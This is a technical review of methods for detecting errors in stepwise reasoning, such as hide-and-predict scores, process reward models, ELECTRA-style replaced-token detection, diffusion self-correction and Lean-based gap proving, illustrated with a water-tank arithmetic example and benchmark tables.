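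Formal checking solves the problem of valid alternatives more directly. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) rewards each command in a proof according to whether the proof checker Lean accepts it, and counts everything after the first error as failed. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) covers logic problems written in ordinary language. The model must state which earlier results and which rule it uses for each step, so that a program can check the step. Both methods can reward a valid step that appears in no reference solution, but they require a strict format that most worked solutions don't follow.

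### Turning wrong fillings into exercises

Wang and colleagues propose reusing the mistakes models make when filling gaps. They would put a wrong filling back into its solution and have a model find and fix the flaw. They expect this to improve a model's ability to check its own work, but they have not tested it. Their experiments all measure whether models solve problems.

Under the proposal, the model would have to report that a written step is wrong, which gap-filling does not require. The mistakes would also be plausible, because a model really made them in that context. However, a filling can differ from the original and still be correct. An exercise built from the XOR example would train the model to reject a true equation, and enough such exercises would teach it to raise false alarms. A program could check the fillings first, as the verifier does in Cheng and colleagues' repair method.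 That would work for arithmetic, but it would be much harder for proofs in ordinary language, which Wang and colleagues wanted to use because programs cannot easily check them.

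## Checking a written step by hiding it and predicting it again

A reconstruction reward grades a model's prediction against the original step, which is taken to be correct. A checker can do the reverse and judge the written step against the model's prediction. It hides a step in a solution that may contain mistakes, has a gap-filling model predict it, and treats a large mismatch as evidence that the written step is wrong. This method needs no training on errors, so it is the most direct way to use gap-filling skill to detect them.

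### A score for one step

Let s be the written step, C the text that the model can read, and ŝ the step to which the model gives the highest probability in that context. One possible score is

D = log p(ŝ | C) − log p(s | C).

D is zero if the written step is the model's first choice, and it rises as the written step becomes less probable relative to that choice. The checker flags the step if D exceeds a threshold. With natural logarithms, a threshold of 3 means that the first choice must be more than about 20 times as probable as the written step. Comparing the two is fairer than using p(s | C) alone, because a solution can sometimes continue in many reasonable ways, each with a low probability.

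A lower threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms. To choose a threshold sensibly, a developer needs some solutions with known errors and some known to be sound, so the method still requires some labels.

Any left-to-right model can score a step using the problem and the earlier steps. Using the later steps as well requires a model that can infill, such as MathFimer, although Yan and colleagues did not test MathFimer for checking steps.

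Suppose a model reads the faulty tank solution with its second step hidden. The solution ends with 190 + 30 = 220. The table gives invented probabilities for three possible second steps, and the score each would get if it were the written one.

| Second step | Correct? | Probability, earlier text only | D | Probability, last line also in view | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 − 60 = 180 | Yes | 0.80 | 0 | 0.10 | 2.1 |
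| 240 − 60 = 190 | No | 0.004 | 5.3 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 240 × 3/4 = 180 | Yes | 0.002 | 6.0 | 0.0005 | 7.4 |

When the model is given only the earlier text, it rates 180 as more likely than 190, and a threshold of 3 correctly flags 190. When it is also given the later line 190 + 30 = 220, it rates 190 as more likely, so the error scores zero and isn't flagged. The score measures how well a step fits the text around it, and a false step fits well when later text builds on it.

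The bottom row is a false alarm. Taking three quarters of 240 is correct, but the first line ends with 60, so the next step is much more likely to be a subtraction. When predicted from the earlier text, this correct step gets a higher score than the error, so any threshold that flags the error also flags the correct step.

Later text can also help. If the author had written 190 but continued with 180 + 30 = 210, the text before and after the step would both make 180 the likelier prediction. The checker GPRM also did better when given the later steps, perhaps because it was trained on diagnoses of errors and learned not to treat later text as necessarily correct.

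Another option is to hide part of the question, which the author of the solution did not write. The method in *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification* (2023) masks a number in the question and has a model recover it from a proposed answer. If the proposed answer is that the tank ends with 220 litres, it must have started with about 253, but the number in the question is 240. This shows that 220 is wrong, though not which step caused the error.

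### Comparing results instead of wording

The log-probability of a whole step is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so long steps tend to score worse than short ones, and a few rare words can outweigh a wrong number. *From Tokens to Steps* (2026) instead scores a step by the lowest log-probability of any of its tokens. A wrong number can then lower the score of a long step as much as that of a short one, but an unexpected word can also give a correct step a low score.

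Miao, Teh and Rainforth (2023), in *SelfCheck*, had a language model compare results instead of using probabilities. The model first describes what a step is trying to do and picks out the earlier steps and facts the step relies on. In a separate call, it carries out the task again without seeing the original step. Finally, it judges whether the new result supports the original, contradicts it or is not directly related to it.

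In SelfCheck's example, a solution starts from 6x = x² + y² and completes the square to get a circle of radius 3/2. The model's new attempt gives the correct radius, 3, which contradicts the original step, so SelfCheck flags that step. SelfCheck would probably pass 240 × 3/4 = 180, because a fresh calculation of the remaining water also gives 180. Some tasks, such as simplifying an equation, have several valid results, so SelfCheck also has a "not directly related" verdict, which lowers confidence in the solution less than a contradiction does.

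The method can miss errors in a solution's plan. If a solution adds 60 litres where it should subtract them, the model may describe the task as "add the 60 litres", do the same addition and get a matching result.

On 100 problems with GPT-3.5, SelfCheck judged whether whole solutions were correct with 66.7% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Asking the model to check a whole solution at once gave 55.0%. Most of the improvement came from breaking the task up. When the model was given the same selected information but looked for errors directly instead of redoing the step, it reached 63.1%, or 64.2% with a worked example. Redoing the step added only about three points, measured on a small sample with a now very old model.

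Miao and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5 was slightly better than GPT-4 at checking GPT-4's solutions to GSM8K problems. They suggest this is because two different models make less similar mistakes. Any check that hides a step and predicts it again will miss an error if the checking model would make the same one, because its prediction will match the faulty step.

### A wrong digit that comes back

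Masked diffusion language models suit this kind of check because they already predict hidden tokens from the text on both sides. *Wide-In, Narrow-Out* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) runs the check during generation. The model writes several tokens at once, while using an extra row of placeholders to predict every token in the current block again. Each placeholder's prediction uses the rest of the text but not the token in its own position. If a written token gets a probability below 0.9, the model masks it and tries again later.

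With this method, LLaDA, an open masked diffusion model, solved 75.8% of GSM8K problems instead of 73.2%, in about 42 rounds of writing instead of 256. Its accuracy on Sudoku rose only from 14.2% to 15.2%. Rejecting a correct token does little harm here, because the model can write the same token again. Such false alarms would matter more in a checker that reports errors to people, and Hong and colleagues do not report how many of the rejected tokens were wrong.

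*Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on tokens known to be wrong. The test used 190 Sudoku puzzles on a 4 × 4 grid. Each puzzle has a unique solution, so every cell has exactly one correct digit. A version of LLaDA fine-tuned on worked Sudoku solutions wrote its reasoning and the completed grid.

Right after the model filled a cell with a wrong digit, the researchers masked only that cell and had the model predict it again. The model gave the wrong digit a mean probability of 0.869 and rarely ranked the correct one above it. After sixteen more rounds of writing, the mean was 0.962, although the two averages cover different sets of errors. D would be zero for most of these wrong digits, so no threshold would catch them. They resemble the 190 in the tank solution once the last line is visible.

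Pointing out the errors did not help much either. For 77 failed puzzles, Oh and colleagues used the known solution to mask all the wrong cells and no others. The model repaired only 6 puzzles. With all the wrong digits hidden, they could not have supported each other, so the support for them must have come from the text that remained. Removing some of the model's reasoning as well raised the number of repairs to 13. Even using the known answer to choose the best amount to remove for each puzzle gave only 15. The model may be unable to solve some of the others.

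### Information that the probabilities do not show

The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's hidden states (the numbers it computes internally at each position). The probe learned from cells labelled as right or wrong, then rated cells in other puzzles. The researchers compared the probe with the model's confidence, the probability of its top choice.

The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong cell gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. It does not depend on a threshold. On finished grids, the probe scored 0.838 and confidence scored 0.685. At the moment the model first chose a digit, the probe scored 0.866 and confidence scored 0.732.

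The difference is larger when cells are compared within a single puzzle. In 73 finished grids that contained both right and wrong cells, a related detector averaged 0.817 and confidence averaged 0.489, which is about chance. Confidence apparently helped somewhat in identifying which puzzles had gone badly, but hardly helped in identifying which cells were wrong.

The hidden states therefore contain information about errors that the output probabilities do not reveal. This does not mean that the model uses the information, and the repair results suggest that it makes little use of it. The comparison also favours the probe, since it learned from labelled errors and confidence had no such help. For someone building a checker, reading the hidden states may work better than comparing predictions, but it requires labels. (Other researchers have trained diffusion models on wrong tokens, which may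 make their confidence a better guide to errors.)

Sudoku lacks much of what makes prose difficult to check. Each cell has one correct digit, so any other digit is an error, and nothing in Sudoku corresponds to the unusual but correct step 240 × 3/4 = 180. A step in prose can be correct in many wordings, and it can be true without being justified. The Sudoku model was also judging its own choices. Hiding and predicting should work better on another author's errors, because they may not match what the checker would have written.

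*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) provides some related evidence from prose. The researchers had LLaDA check factual claims and delayed its verdict until it had written part of a justification. The model often had the right verdict early and reversed it as the justification grew, which is another case where accumulated text led a model towards an error.

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning*, compared probabilities with hidden states in two left-to-right models that answered medical and biological questions in steps. They measured how improbable each step was to the model that wrote it. This measure detected factual errors with an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.61, while a probe that follows how the hidden state changes from layer to layer scored between 0.73 and 0.79. The probe also learned from labelled steps, and the study tested factual errors rather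 than faulty inferences. Still, the gap between hidden states and probabilities evidently isn't limited to Sudoku or to diffusion models.

### Predicting failure instead of finding the error

Because locating errors had not been enough to repair them, Oh and colleagues built a verifier, DiVR, that predicts whether a partly written solution will reach the right answer. It uses the same model that writes the solutions, plus a small set of added weights. They trained it on the model's own solutions, labelling every stage of each solution by whether the final answer was correct. After each block of 32 tokens, DiVR scores the text so far. If the score is below 0.5, the model writes four alternative blocks and replaces the original only if the best one scores higher.

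To find out how much the verifier mattered, they kept this procedure and changed only the score that controlled it. The table shows the results for LLaDA fine-tuned on GSM8K.

| Score used to decide when to rewrite | GSM8K problems solved | Computation, relative to no rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 68.7% | 1.0 |
| The model's yes-or-no judgment of its own text | 67.9% | 3.6 |
| The model's confidence | 72.2% | 2.5 |
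| A classifier on the unchanged hidden states | 74.2% | 3.1 |
| DiVR | 78.8% | 2.1 |

Probability was an even poorer guide to whole solutions. When the model wrote four solutions to each problem, choosing the one with the highest average log-probability gave the correct answer 68.5% of the time, about the same as choosing at random. Choosing with DiVR gave 82.2%. This is a reason to doubt that D would work well on a model's own work, although the result may not apply to single steps, which are much smaller than whole solutions.

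A low DiVR score means that similar attempts tended to fail, but the text so far may contain no false step. On GSM8K, DiVR flagged the first block in 76% of the solutions that would reach a wrong answer and in 22% of those that would reach a correct one. Since most solutions were correct, about 39% of its flags were on solutions that would have succeeded. Rewriting such a block does little harm, but telling an author that it contains an error would be a false alarm.

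The repairs also show why masking one wrong token helps so little. Of the 154 GSM8K solutions that DiVR corrected, 114 diverged from the original in the first block. That block usually establishes how the problem is interpreted, and the rest of the solution builds on that interpretation.

### Predicting the verdict instead of the step

An ordinary language model can also predict a verdict on a step, so that a correct step no longer has to be a likely one. Gadetsky and colleagues do this for their unsupervised process reward model, uPRM. They instruct a model to put a plus sign after each correct step and a minus sign after an incorrect one. To test the hypothesis that step j is the first error, they put a plus after every earlier step and a minus after step j. The score is the total log-probability that the model gives to those signs,

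S(j) = log p₁⁺ + … + log p_{j−1}⁺ + log p_j⁻,

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities of a plus and a minus after the step in question. For the hypothesis that there is no error, every sign is a plus.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model assigns probabilities of 0.95, 0.20 and 0.60 to a plus after the three lines of the faulty tank solution. The score is −3.0 for an error in the first line, −0.3 for the second, −2.6 for the third and −2.2 for no error, so the method picks the second line. Each verdict depends only on the text up to that step, so the later 220 cannot make 190 look right.

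Gadetsky and colleagues improve on this by scoring about 13 solutions in one long prompt. The solutions at the start, with their proposed signs, act as examples for the ones that follow. The joint score can be very high when every solution gets the same label, such as "no error", so the team penalises a batch if more than about three quarters of its labels put the error in the first step or report none.

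Reinforcement learning then trains uPRM to choose error positions with a high joint score. Both the scoring model and uPRM come from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a general model. The training solutions come from PRM800K, with the human labels removed. After training, uPRM reads one solution at a time. The table compares its ProcessBench results with those of the untrained model using S(j) alone.

| Problems | First errors found, S(j) alone | First errors found, uPRM | Sound solutions passed, S(j) alone | Sound solutions passed, uPRM | F1, S(j) alone | F1, uPRM |
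|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 37% | 44% | 75% | 89% | 49.8 | 58.3 |
| MATH | 33% | 41% | 61% | 72% | 42.8 | 52.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 22% | 35% | 46% | 55% | 29.4 | 42.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 19% | 34% | 44% | 48% | 26.6 | 39.8 |

Both accuracies rose on all four sets. A checker that had only become stricter or more lenient would normally gain on one and lose on the other, so uPRM probably became better at telling sound steps from faulty ones. It still missed more than half of the first errors on every set, and it flagged errors in 52% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions. Its average F1 is about 48, compared with 75.8 for GPRM, which is the same size but learned from written diagnoses.

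uPRM does better at choosing answers. When it picked one of eight solutions to each problem, 60.1% of its choices were correct on average, against 60.0% for a similar model trained with human step labels. Gadetsky and colleagues conclude that a reward model can be useful without locating errors precisely. The reverse also follows, that success at choosing answers is weak evidence of error detection.

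### Searching for labels that explain the answer

Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, use the correct final answer as a clue. Their method, veracity search, labels each step true or false and looks for the set of labels that makes the correct answer most probable. If x is the problem, z the written steps, v the labels and y* the correct answer, the score is

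R(v) = p(v | x, z) × p(y* | x, z, v).

The first factor is the probability the model assigns to the labels, and the second is the probability it assigns to the correct answer given the labels. Kim and colleagues describe this as infilling, but it hides the labels and leaves the steps visible.

With n steps there are 2ⁿ possible sets of labels, too many to try for a long solution. The search begins with labels chosen one step at a time, then repeatedly picks a step at random and tries flipping its label. It always accepts a flip that raises R, and it accepts one that lowers R with a probability that depends on the size of the drop. For a given drop, this probability decreases as the search goes on. Accepting some drops early helps the search avoid getting stuck on a poor set of labels.

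In the tank problem, the correct answer is 210. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.50 to calling all three lines true, but with those labels gives 210 a probability of only 0.02, because the solution ends in 220. Suppose it gives 0.05 to calling only the second line false, and with those labels gives 210 a probability of 0.60. R is 0.01 for the first set of labels and 0.03 for the second, so the search would accept the flip, even though the model initially favoured calling every line true.

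The researchers tested four small open models on three kinds of reasoning. ProntoQA consists of logic problems about invented categories, and CommonsenseQA consists of everyday questions. The table shows the average share of steps labeled correctly. The comparison column shows the best result from prompting the same model to label the steps, also with the correct answer supplied.

| Model | ProntoQA, prompting | ProntoQA, search | GSM8K, prompting | GSM8K, search | CommonsenseQA, prompting | CommonsenseQA, search |
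|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.90 |

The gains are much smaller in mathematics, and Kim and colleagues give a plausible reason. When a true-or-false statement is wrong, labelling it false also corrects it, because its opposite is right. But in arithmetic, labelling 240 − 60 = 190 as false does not give the model the 180 it needs to reach 210.

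Most of the errors in these tests were artificial. For GSM8K, the team had GPT-4.1 write solutions, assumed they were correct, and introduced errors into some steps. In the tests of longer ProntoQA problems, they negated half the statements, far more than would be wrong in a typical solution. The figures also count every step, so they are not comparable with ProcessBench scores.

A checker seldom has the correct answer, so Kim and colleagues also trained models to predict the labels without it, using the search results as training examples. On ProntoQA problems with longer chains than those in training, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model labelled about 96% of steps correctly, compared with 67% when it was prompted rather than trained. Negating the statements the trained model flagged raised the share of correct final answers from 52% to 81%. They did not report the same test for mathematics.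 They add in their ICLR 2026 slides that identifying errors is not sufficient for reasoning tasks.

uPRM and veracity search both start from ordinary left-to-right models and use those models' existing probabilities, so neither depends on training with masked steps. Their results show that a model's probabilities can help find errors without step labels, but not that training a model to fill gaps improves this ability. To show that, researchers would need a gap-filling model that beats such methods when starting from the same base model.

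### When a program can prove the step

The false alarm on 240 × 3/4 = 180 arose because the score depends on how likely a step is. A proof checker such as Lean accepts any valid proof, however unusual. With a checker, we can test a written step by having a model try to prove it from what came before. In the tank problem, the premises are that the tank held 240 litres and that someone drained 60. There is a valid proof from these premises that 180 litres remain, but none that 190 do.

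*ProofGap* (Xie, Hui and colleagues, 2026) turns textbook solutions into tasks of this kind. The team started with 3,015 exercises in mathematical analysis, the field that includes limits, derivatives and integrals. Their software divided the solutions into 26,116 gaps, each consisting of the facts available at that point and a claim to prove from them. The model has to write a proof that Lean accepts. Every gap comes with a proof that Lean has already checked, which the model does not see, so each claim is known to follow from those facts.

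Even so, the best specialised prover, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, proved only 35.4% of the gaps with eight attempts at each, and none of its failures reflected a false step. General models did much better. On a balanced sample of 280 gaps, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-sol each proved 87.9%, compared with 39.3% for Goedel.

Suppose a checker flags every step it cannot prove, 5% of the steps are false, and the prover never proves a false one. With Goedel's success rate on the full set, the checker would flag about 66% of all steps, and fewer than 8% of the flags would be real errors. With a success rate of 87.9%, it would flag about 17% of the steps, and 30% of the flags would be real errors. Stronger provers would raise that share further, but as long as they fail on some true steps, a failed proof won't establish that a step is false.

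Translation can also cause errors. Solutions in analysis often leave conditions unstated, such as that a denominator is not zero. If the formal version omits such a condition, a step that was sound in the original may have no proof. A bad translation can also turn a false step into a true one, which would then pass the check. Xie and colleagues had several language models compare each formal statement with its source, and people settled the doubtful cases. A checker for new solutions would need an equally reliable translation, probably with less human help.

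The gaps also treat the earlier steps of a solution as established facts. That is reasonable for textbook solutions, but a false step would become a premise for everything after it. Once 240 − 60 = 190 is a premise, any later claim can be proved, because the premise contradicts ordinary arithmetic and anything follows from a contradiction. A checker built this way would have to stop at the first step it could not prove, or leave that step out of the later premises. ProofGap does not test this because it includes no invalid steps.

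Trying to prove the opposite as well can make a failed proof attempt more informative. A proof that the tank does not contain 190 litres would show that the step is false, not merely hard to prove. This would not settle the case of an unjustified step, where the premises may be too weak to prove either the claim or its opposite.

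## Training on wrong content instead of blanks

Few solutions are written in a form a proof checker can read, so a model checking them usually has to recognise errors from the text alone. Filling blanks gives it little practice at this, because a placeholder shows where the problem is. If training replaces the blank with plausible but wrong content, the model has to find the problem before it can fix it.

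### What a loss on blanks leaves out

Let x be a text and z a copy of it in which some tokens are blank. Masked diffusion language models learn by reducing the sum, over the blank positions i only, of

−log p(x_i | z).

Such a model also outputs probabilities at the visible positions, but the loss ignores them. For example, if the model reads 240 − 60 = [blank], training rewards it for predicting 180, but the probability it gives to the visible 60 doesn't affect the loss. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* that this is why these models often fail to revise wrong tokens.

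They measured the problem on program code, where running the program shows whether a change is an error. They swapped one to five tokens in correct programs for others of the same kind, such as "!=" for "==", and kept only the programs that then failed their tests. When a program had one wrong token, LLaDA-8B-Base gave that token a probability 0.235 lower on average than the correct tokens. The wrong token had the lowest probability in 17.8% of these programs and was among the five lowest in 77.0%. Dream-7B-Base, another open diffusion model, had a larger average difference of 0.578 but ranked the wrong token lowest in only 9.4% of cases. A large average difference isn't enough to locate an error if a few correct tokens have even lower probabilities.

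These models can partly distinguish wrong visible tokens from correct ones. *Training-Free Self-Correction for Multimodal Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a text-and-image model gave altered tokens a lower average probability than correct ones, without being trained to do so. Training on blanks can evidently produce this ability as a by-product, but the loss does not require it.

Training text can contain wrong tokens instead of blanks, as in the random-token version of masked-thought fine-tuning. This doesn't directly train a model to notice errors unless the loss also depends on how the model judges those tokens.

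### Replaced-token detection

Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *ELECTRA*, introduced a loss that covers every visible token. They train two models together. A small one, the generator, fills in blanks that cover 15% of a text. The other, the discriminator, reads the filled-in text, which no longer contains any placeholders, and estimates for each token the probability D that it is the original. The discriminator's loss is the sum over all positions of

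−log D if the token is the original, and −log(1 − D) if it is not.

If the generator hides "drained" in "she drained a quarter of the tank" and writes "filled", the discriminator should give "filled" a low D. If it writes "drained", the token counts as original. In one experiment, a generator got 65% of the blanks right, which would leave only about 5% of all tokens wrong.

Clark and colleagues compared ELECTRA with BERT and three intermediate methods to find out where the benefit came from. They trained each model further on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, before testing it.

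| What the model reads | What it learns to output | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholders (BERT) | The original token at each blank | 82.2 |
| Generator's fills | The original token at each filled position | 82.4 |
| Generator's fills | Original or replaced, at filled positions only | 82.4 |
| Generator's fills | The original token at every position | 84.3 |
| Generator's fills (ELECTRA) | Original or replaced, at every position | 85.0 |

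Swapping placeholders for plausible words made almost no difference by itself. Most of the improvement came from computing the loss on every token, including the correct ones. But GLUE does not directly measure error detection, so later work on grammar provides more relevant evidence.

### Grammatical errors and copying errors

In grammatical error detection, a model marks the incorrect words in a sentence. In *Multi-Class Grammatical Error Detection for Correction*, Yuan, Taslimipoor and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned three pre-trained models on the same exam essays by learners of English, in which annotators had marked the errors. The table gives F0.5, a variant of F1 that puts more weight on precision.

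| Test set | BERT | XLNet | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam essays (FCE) | 67.88 | 69.75 | 72.93 |
| BEA development set | 59.23 | 63.23 | 65.54 |
| CoNLL-2014, one set of annotations | 45.60 | 48.64 | 51.19 |
| CoNLL-2014, another set of annotations | 53.80 | 58.68 | 64.73 |

On the exam essays, ELECTRA found slightly more errors than BERT (50.5% recall, compared with 48.0%) and raised noticeably fewer false alarms (82.1% precision, compared with 75.7%).

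The comparison with BERT is not a fair test of the two training signals because, according to Clark and colleagues' figures, the fully trained large ELECTRA used about 16 times as much computation as the original large BERT and ten times as much text. XLNet is a better baseline because it used the same text as ELECTRA and slightly more computation. Like BERT, it learns by predicting hidden tokens, though without placeholders. ELECTRA still scored two to six points higher than XLNet.

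Davis, Bryant and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for targeted syntactic knowledge through grammatical error detection*, left the pre-trained models unchanged and trained only a linear probe on their hidden states. The probe had to find verbs that do not agree with their subjects, as in "the farmer near the parents smile". BERT and ELECTRA were pre-trained on the same collections of text and, by Clark and colleagues' figures, with equal computation for models of this size. The probe reached an F1 of 0.95 with ELECTRA and 0.89 with BERT when trained on language learners' essays, and 0.89 and 0.73 when trained on corrections to Wikipedia.

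GPT-2, trained only to predict the next token, scored 0.45 and 0.48. Marking every verb as wrong would score 0.43. The subject comes before the verb in all these sentences, so GPT-2 had already processed the words needed to check the verb. It was also trained on different text, but a model that can continue a sentence evidently doesn't always have hidden states from which a simple probe can detect an error.

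About 1.5% of the tokens in BERT's training text were random replacements that it had to correct, so these comparisons are between a little training on wrong words and a lot of it.

*An Annotated Dataset of Errors in Premodern Greek* (Brooks, Haubold and colleagues, 2024) compares the two signals most directly. The researchers trained seven models from scratch, keeping data and computation as equal as they could. They tested the models on the works of Michael Psellos, an 11th-century Byzantine author, which contain errors by scribes, modern editors and the people or software that digitised the books. A specialist spent over 100 hours judging suspicious words and concluded, for example, that a scribe had written τὸ where Psellos's grammar requires τοῦ.

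With BERT, the researchers hid each word and had the model predict it, comparing the original word only with alternatives within one letter of it. With ELECTRA, they used the discriminator's output. Neither model had been trained on labelled errors. The scores are AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance.

| Who or what introduced the error | ELECTRA | Best BERT version |
|---|---|---|
| Digitisation | 0.75 | 0.65 |
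| Modern printed edition | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Scribe | 0.59 | 0.57 |

The choice of words may have put BERT at a disadvantage. The team used a BERT score to pick the words for the specialist, so both sound and faulty words had high scores, which makes them harder for BERT to separate. Adding 237 random words to the test probably reduced this effect without removing it.

ELECTRA's lead almost disappears on the scribes' errors, though there were only 61 of them. Many survived for centuries because the altered text still makes sense, and in that respect they most resemble a plausible but faulty step in a solution.

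The grammar results are good evidence that practice with wrong words prepares a model to spot errors better than practice with blanks does, but only for errors of form. Whether a verb agrees with its subject depends on a few words and a fixed rule, and a fluent model's training data contains many examples of that rule. Reasoning errors can be harder to detect because a wrong step can be well formed. For example, rejecting 240 − 60 = 190 requires doing the subtraction. A step in a proof can also be true but unjustified, which has no clear counterpart in grammar.

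### Mixing blanks with random tokens

Diffusion models can learn from both kinds of damage at once. von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Interpolating Discrete Diffusion*, developed a method called GIDD that damages a text by an amount t between 0 (intact) and 1 (all blank). In a simplified form of their formula, each token independently

- stays as it is with probability (1 − u)(1 − t),
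- becomes a placeholder with probability (1 − u)t,
- becomes a random token with probability u.

The share of random tokens, u, is zero at t = 0 and t = 1 and highest at t = 0.5. If its maximum is 20%, about 40% of the tokens at that point are intact, 40% are blank and 20% are random. The model has to predict the original token at every position, so it can no longer copy every visible token, because some of them are wrong.

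Adding random tokens made the models slightly worse at ordinary prediction. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, rose from 23.05 with blanks alone to 23.67 with up to 10% random tokens and 24.38 with up to 20%. Accuracy on general benchmarks also tended to fall. Von Rütte and colleagues attribute these declines to the harder task, which may need a larger model.

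In return, the models learned to correct finished text. At each step, the model reads its whole text and proposes new tokens, and the procedure adopts the changed token with the highest probability. This repeats until nothing changes. The team judged quality by perplexity, which is lower when the text is more predictable to a stronger model, Gemma 2 9B. Correction reduced perplexity by up to 55%. Extra computation alone doesn't explain the improvement, because more rounds of ordinary generation levelled off at a perplexity of about 200, while correction brought it below 100. A model trained almost entirely on blanks changed just as many tokens with little benefit, and a standard masked diffusion model made its text worse.

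More predictable text is not necessarily more correct. In one published example, the model had written that Alice has 5 apples, gives 2 of her apples to Bob and is left with zero. It then changed "2 of her apples" to "all of the apples", which made the sentence consistent by changing the premise to fit the wrong result. If the premise had come from a problem, the model would have changed the problem to match its wrong answer. Checking reasoning requires distinguishing the parts of the text that are given from the rest, and the training does not do this.

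*Generalized Discrete Diffusion with Self-Correction* (2026) also mixes blanks and random tokens during pre-training, with a simpler noise process that is easier to tune. Zhang and colleagues showed that much shorter training on an existing model can help too. They blank out part of the text, replace 10% of the remaining tokens with random wrong ones, and use the loss

L = L_blank + 0.1 × L_wrong,

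where L_blank is the average loss for restoring the blanks and L_wrong the average loss for predicting the originals of the wrong visible tokens. Intact tokens do not count.

A controlled comparison used two copies of a diffusion model with half a billion parameters, trained on the same code for 2,000 updates, one with the mixed loss and one with blanks only. On programs with swapped tokens, the mixed-loss model had a larger probability gap between correct and wrong tokens in 14 of 15 combinations of error type and number of errors. It also made more successful repairs at every number of errors. Its advantage was smaller when the wrong tokens were plausible under the base model.

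This loss never rewards the model for giving a correct visible token high probability, so the model could in principle learn to give every visible token low probability. Adding the intact tokens to the loss would prevent that, and ELECTRA benefited from including them. But when Zhang and colleagues added them, further rounds of correction stopped helping, possibly because most visible tokens are correct. The model then learns to copy its input, and fewer wrong tokens fall below the probability threshold for rewriting. ELECTRA avoids this conflict because it uses a separate output, not the token's probability, to classify whether a token is wrong.

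### Scoring tokens with a separate detector

Several recent methods give diffusion models a separate output of this kind. According to *NAVIRA* (2026), PRISM adds a small component that estimates the probability that each written token is correct. The component is trained to predict whether the token matches the original text. *Learn from Your Mistakes* (2026) instead uses one model that fills blanks if there are any, and otherwise corrects text containing wrong tokens from its own output.

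Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BackPlay*, keep the generating model fixed and train only a detector that reads its hidden states. To get realistic errors, they hide much of a correct text, let the model fill some of the blanks, and put these fills into a copy of the text with fewer blanks. A fill that seemed plausible with little context may clash with the rest of the text. During generation, the model masks and rewrites tokens that the detector flags as likely errors.

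Writing more tokens per round is faster but causes more errors, because the model chooses each one without seeing the others. The experiments on GSM8K used LLaDA fine-tuned on mathematics and compared the detector with two alternatives.

| What chooses the tokens to rewrite | Solved, 1 token per round | Solved, 3 per round | Solved, 5 per round | Average passes through the model, 3 per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
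| No rewriting | 75.44% | 61.26% | 47.69% | 52.3 |
| Detector trained on random tokens | 75.74% | 63.61% | 49.37% | 52.7 |
| Random choice | 75.82% | 66.64% | 51.10% | 75.3 |
| Detector trained on the model's own fills | 76.72% | 70.81% | 59.51% | 65.7 |

The detector trained on random tokens barely increased the number of passes, so it probably flagged very little. It had learned to spot words that are obviously out of place, and the model's own mistakes were apparently less obvious. Even choosing tokens at random solved more problems, though it took more computation. A checker trained on errors should therefore be given errors from a source that makes plausible ones.

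When the model wrote one token per round, the best detector added only 1.3 points. Much of its benefit at higher speeds probably comes from repairing conflicts between tokens written at the same time, which are more like typos than faulty reasoning. The scores also measure how many problems were solved rather than how many errors were caught.

### From wrong tokens to wrong steps

The same idea could work for whole steps, as in Wang and colleagues' plan to turn wrong fillings into exercises. A developer would keep the wrong steps a model writes when filling in hidden ones, then train another model to find them in the completed solutions. This could produce many examples without anyone having to invent the mistakes.

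The main difficulty is deciding which replacements are wrong. For single tokens, the methods above compare each replacement with the original. This mislabels some synonyms as wrong, and it is much less reliable for steps, as these possible replacements for the second step of the tank solution show.

| Replacement | Label from comparison with the original | Label from a calculator | Correct label |
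|---|---|---|---|
| 240 − 60 = 180 | Sound | Sound | Sound |
| 240 × 3/4 = 180 | Faulty | Sound | Sound |
| 240 − 60 = 190 | Faulty | Faulty | Faulty |
| 60 + 120 = 180 | Faulty | Sound | Unjustified |

Suppose 70 out of 100 replacements match the original, 20 are valid alternatives and 10 are wrong. Comparing them with the original would label 30 as faulty, even though 20 of those are valid. Checking the arithmetic with a calculator avoids this problem but misses the error in the last row, where the 120 has no basis in the problem.

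Oh and colleagues make the same objection to token detectors that learn from a reference text. For DiVR, they used final-answer labels, which allow any valid route but do not show which step went wrong. A developer could run several checks and discard replacements for which the results differ, but this could remove the subtle errors that are most useful for training a checker.

The detector might also learn to recognise the gap-filling model's style instead of its errors. Clark and colleagues found that ELECTRA worked best when the generator was a quarter to half the size of the discriminator. They suspect that a stronger generator makes the discriminator spend much of its capacity on modelling the generator instead of the language. A correct single-token fill is identical to the original, but a correct replacement for a reasoning step can differ in length, notation or phrasing. If all the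 replaced steps in the training data are wrong, a detector could score well just by flagging steps whose style differs from the original author's. The training data should therefore include correct replacements by the same model, labelled as sound, and the test should use errors from other authors.

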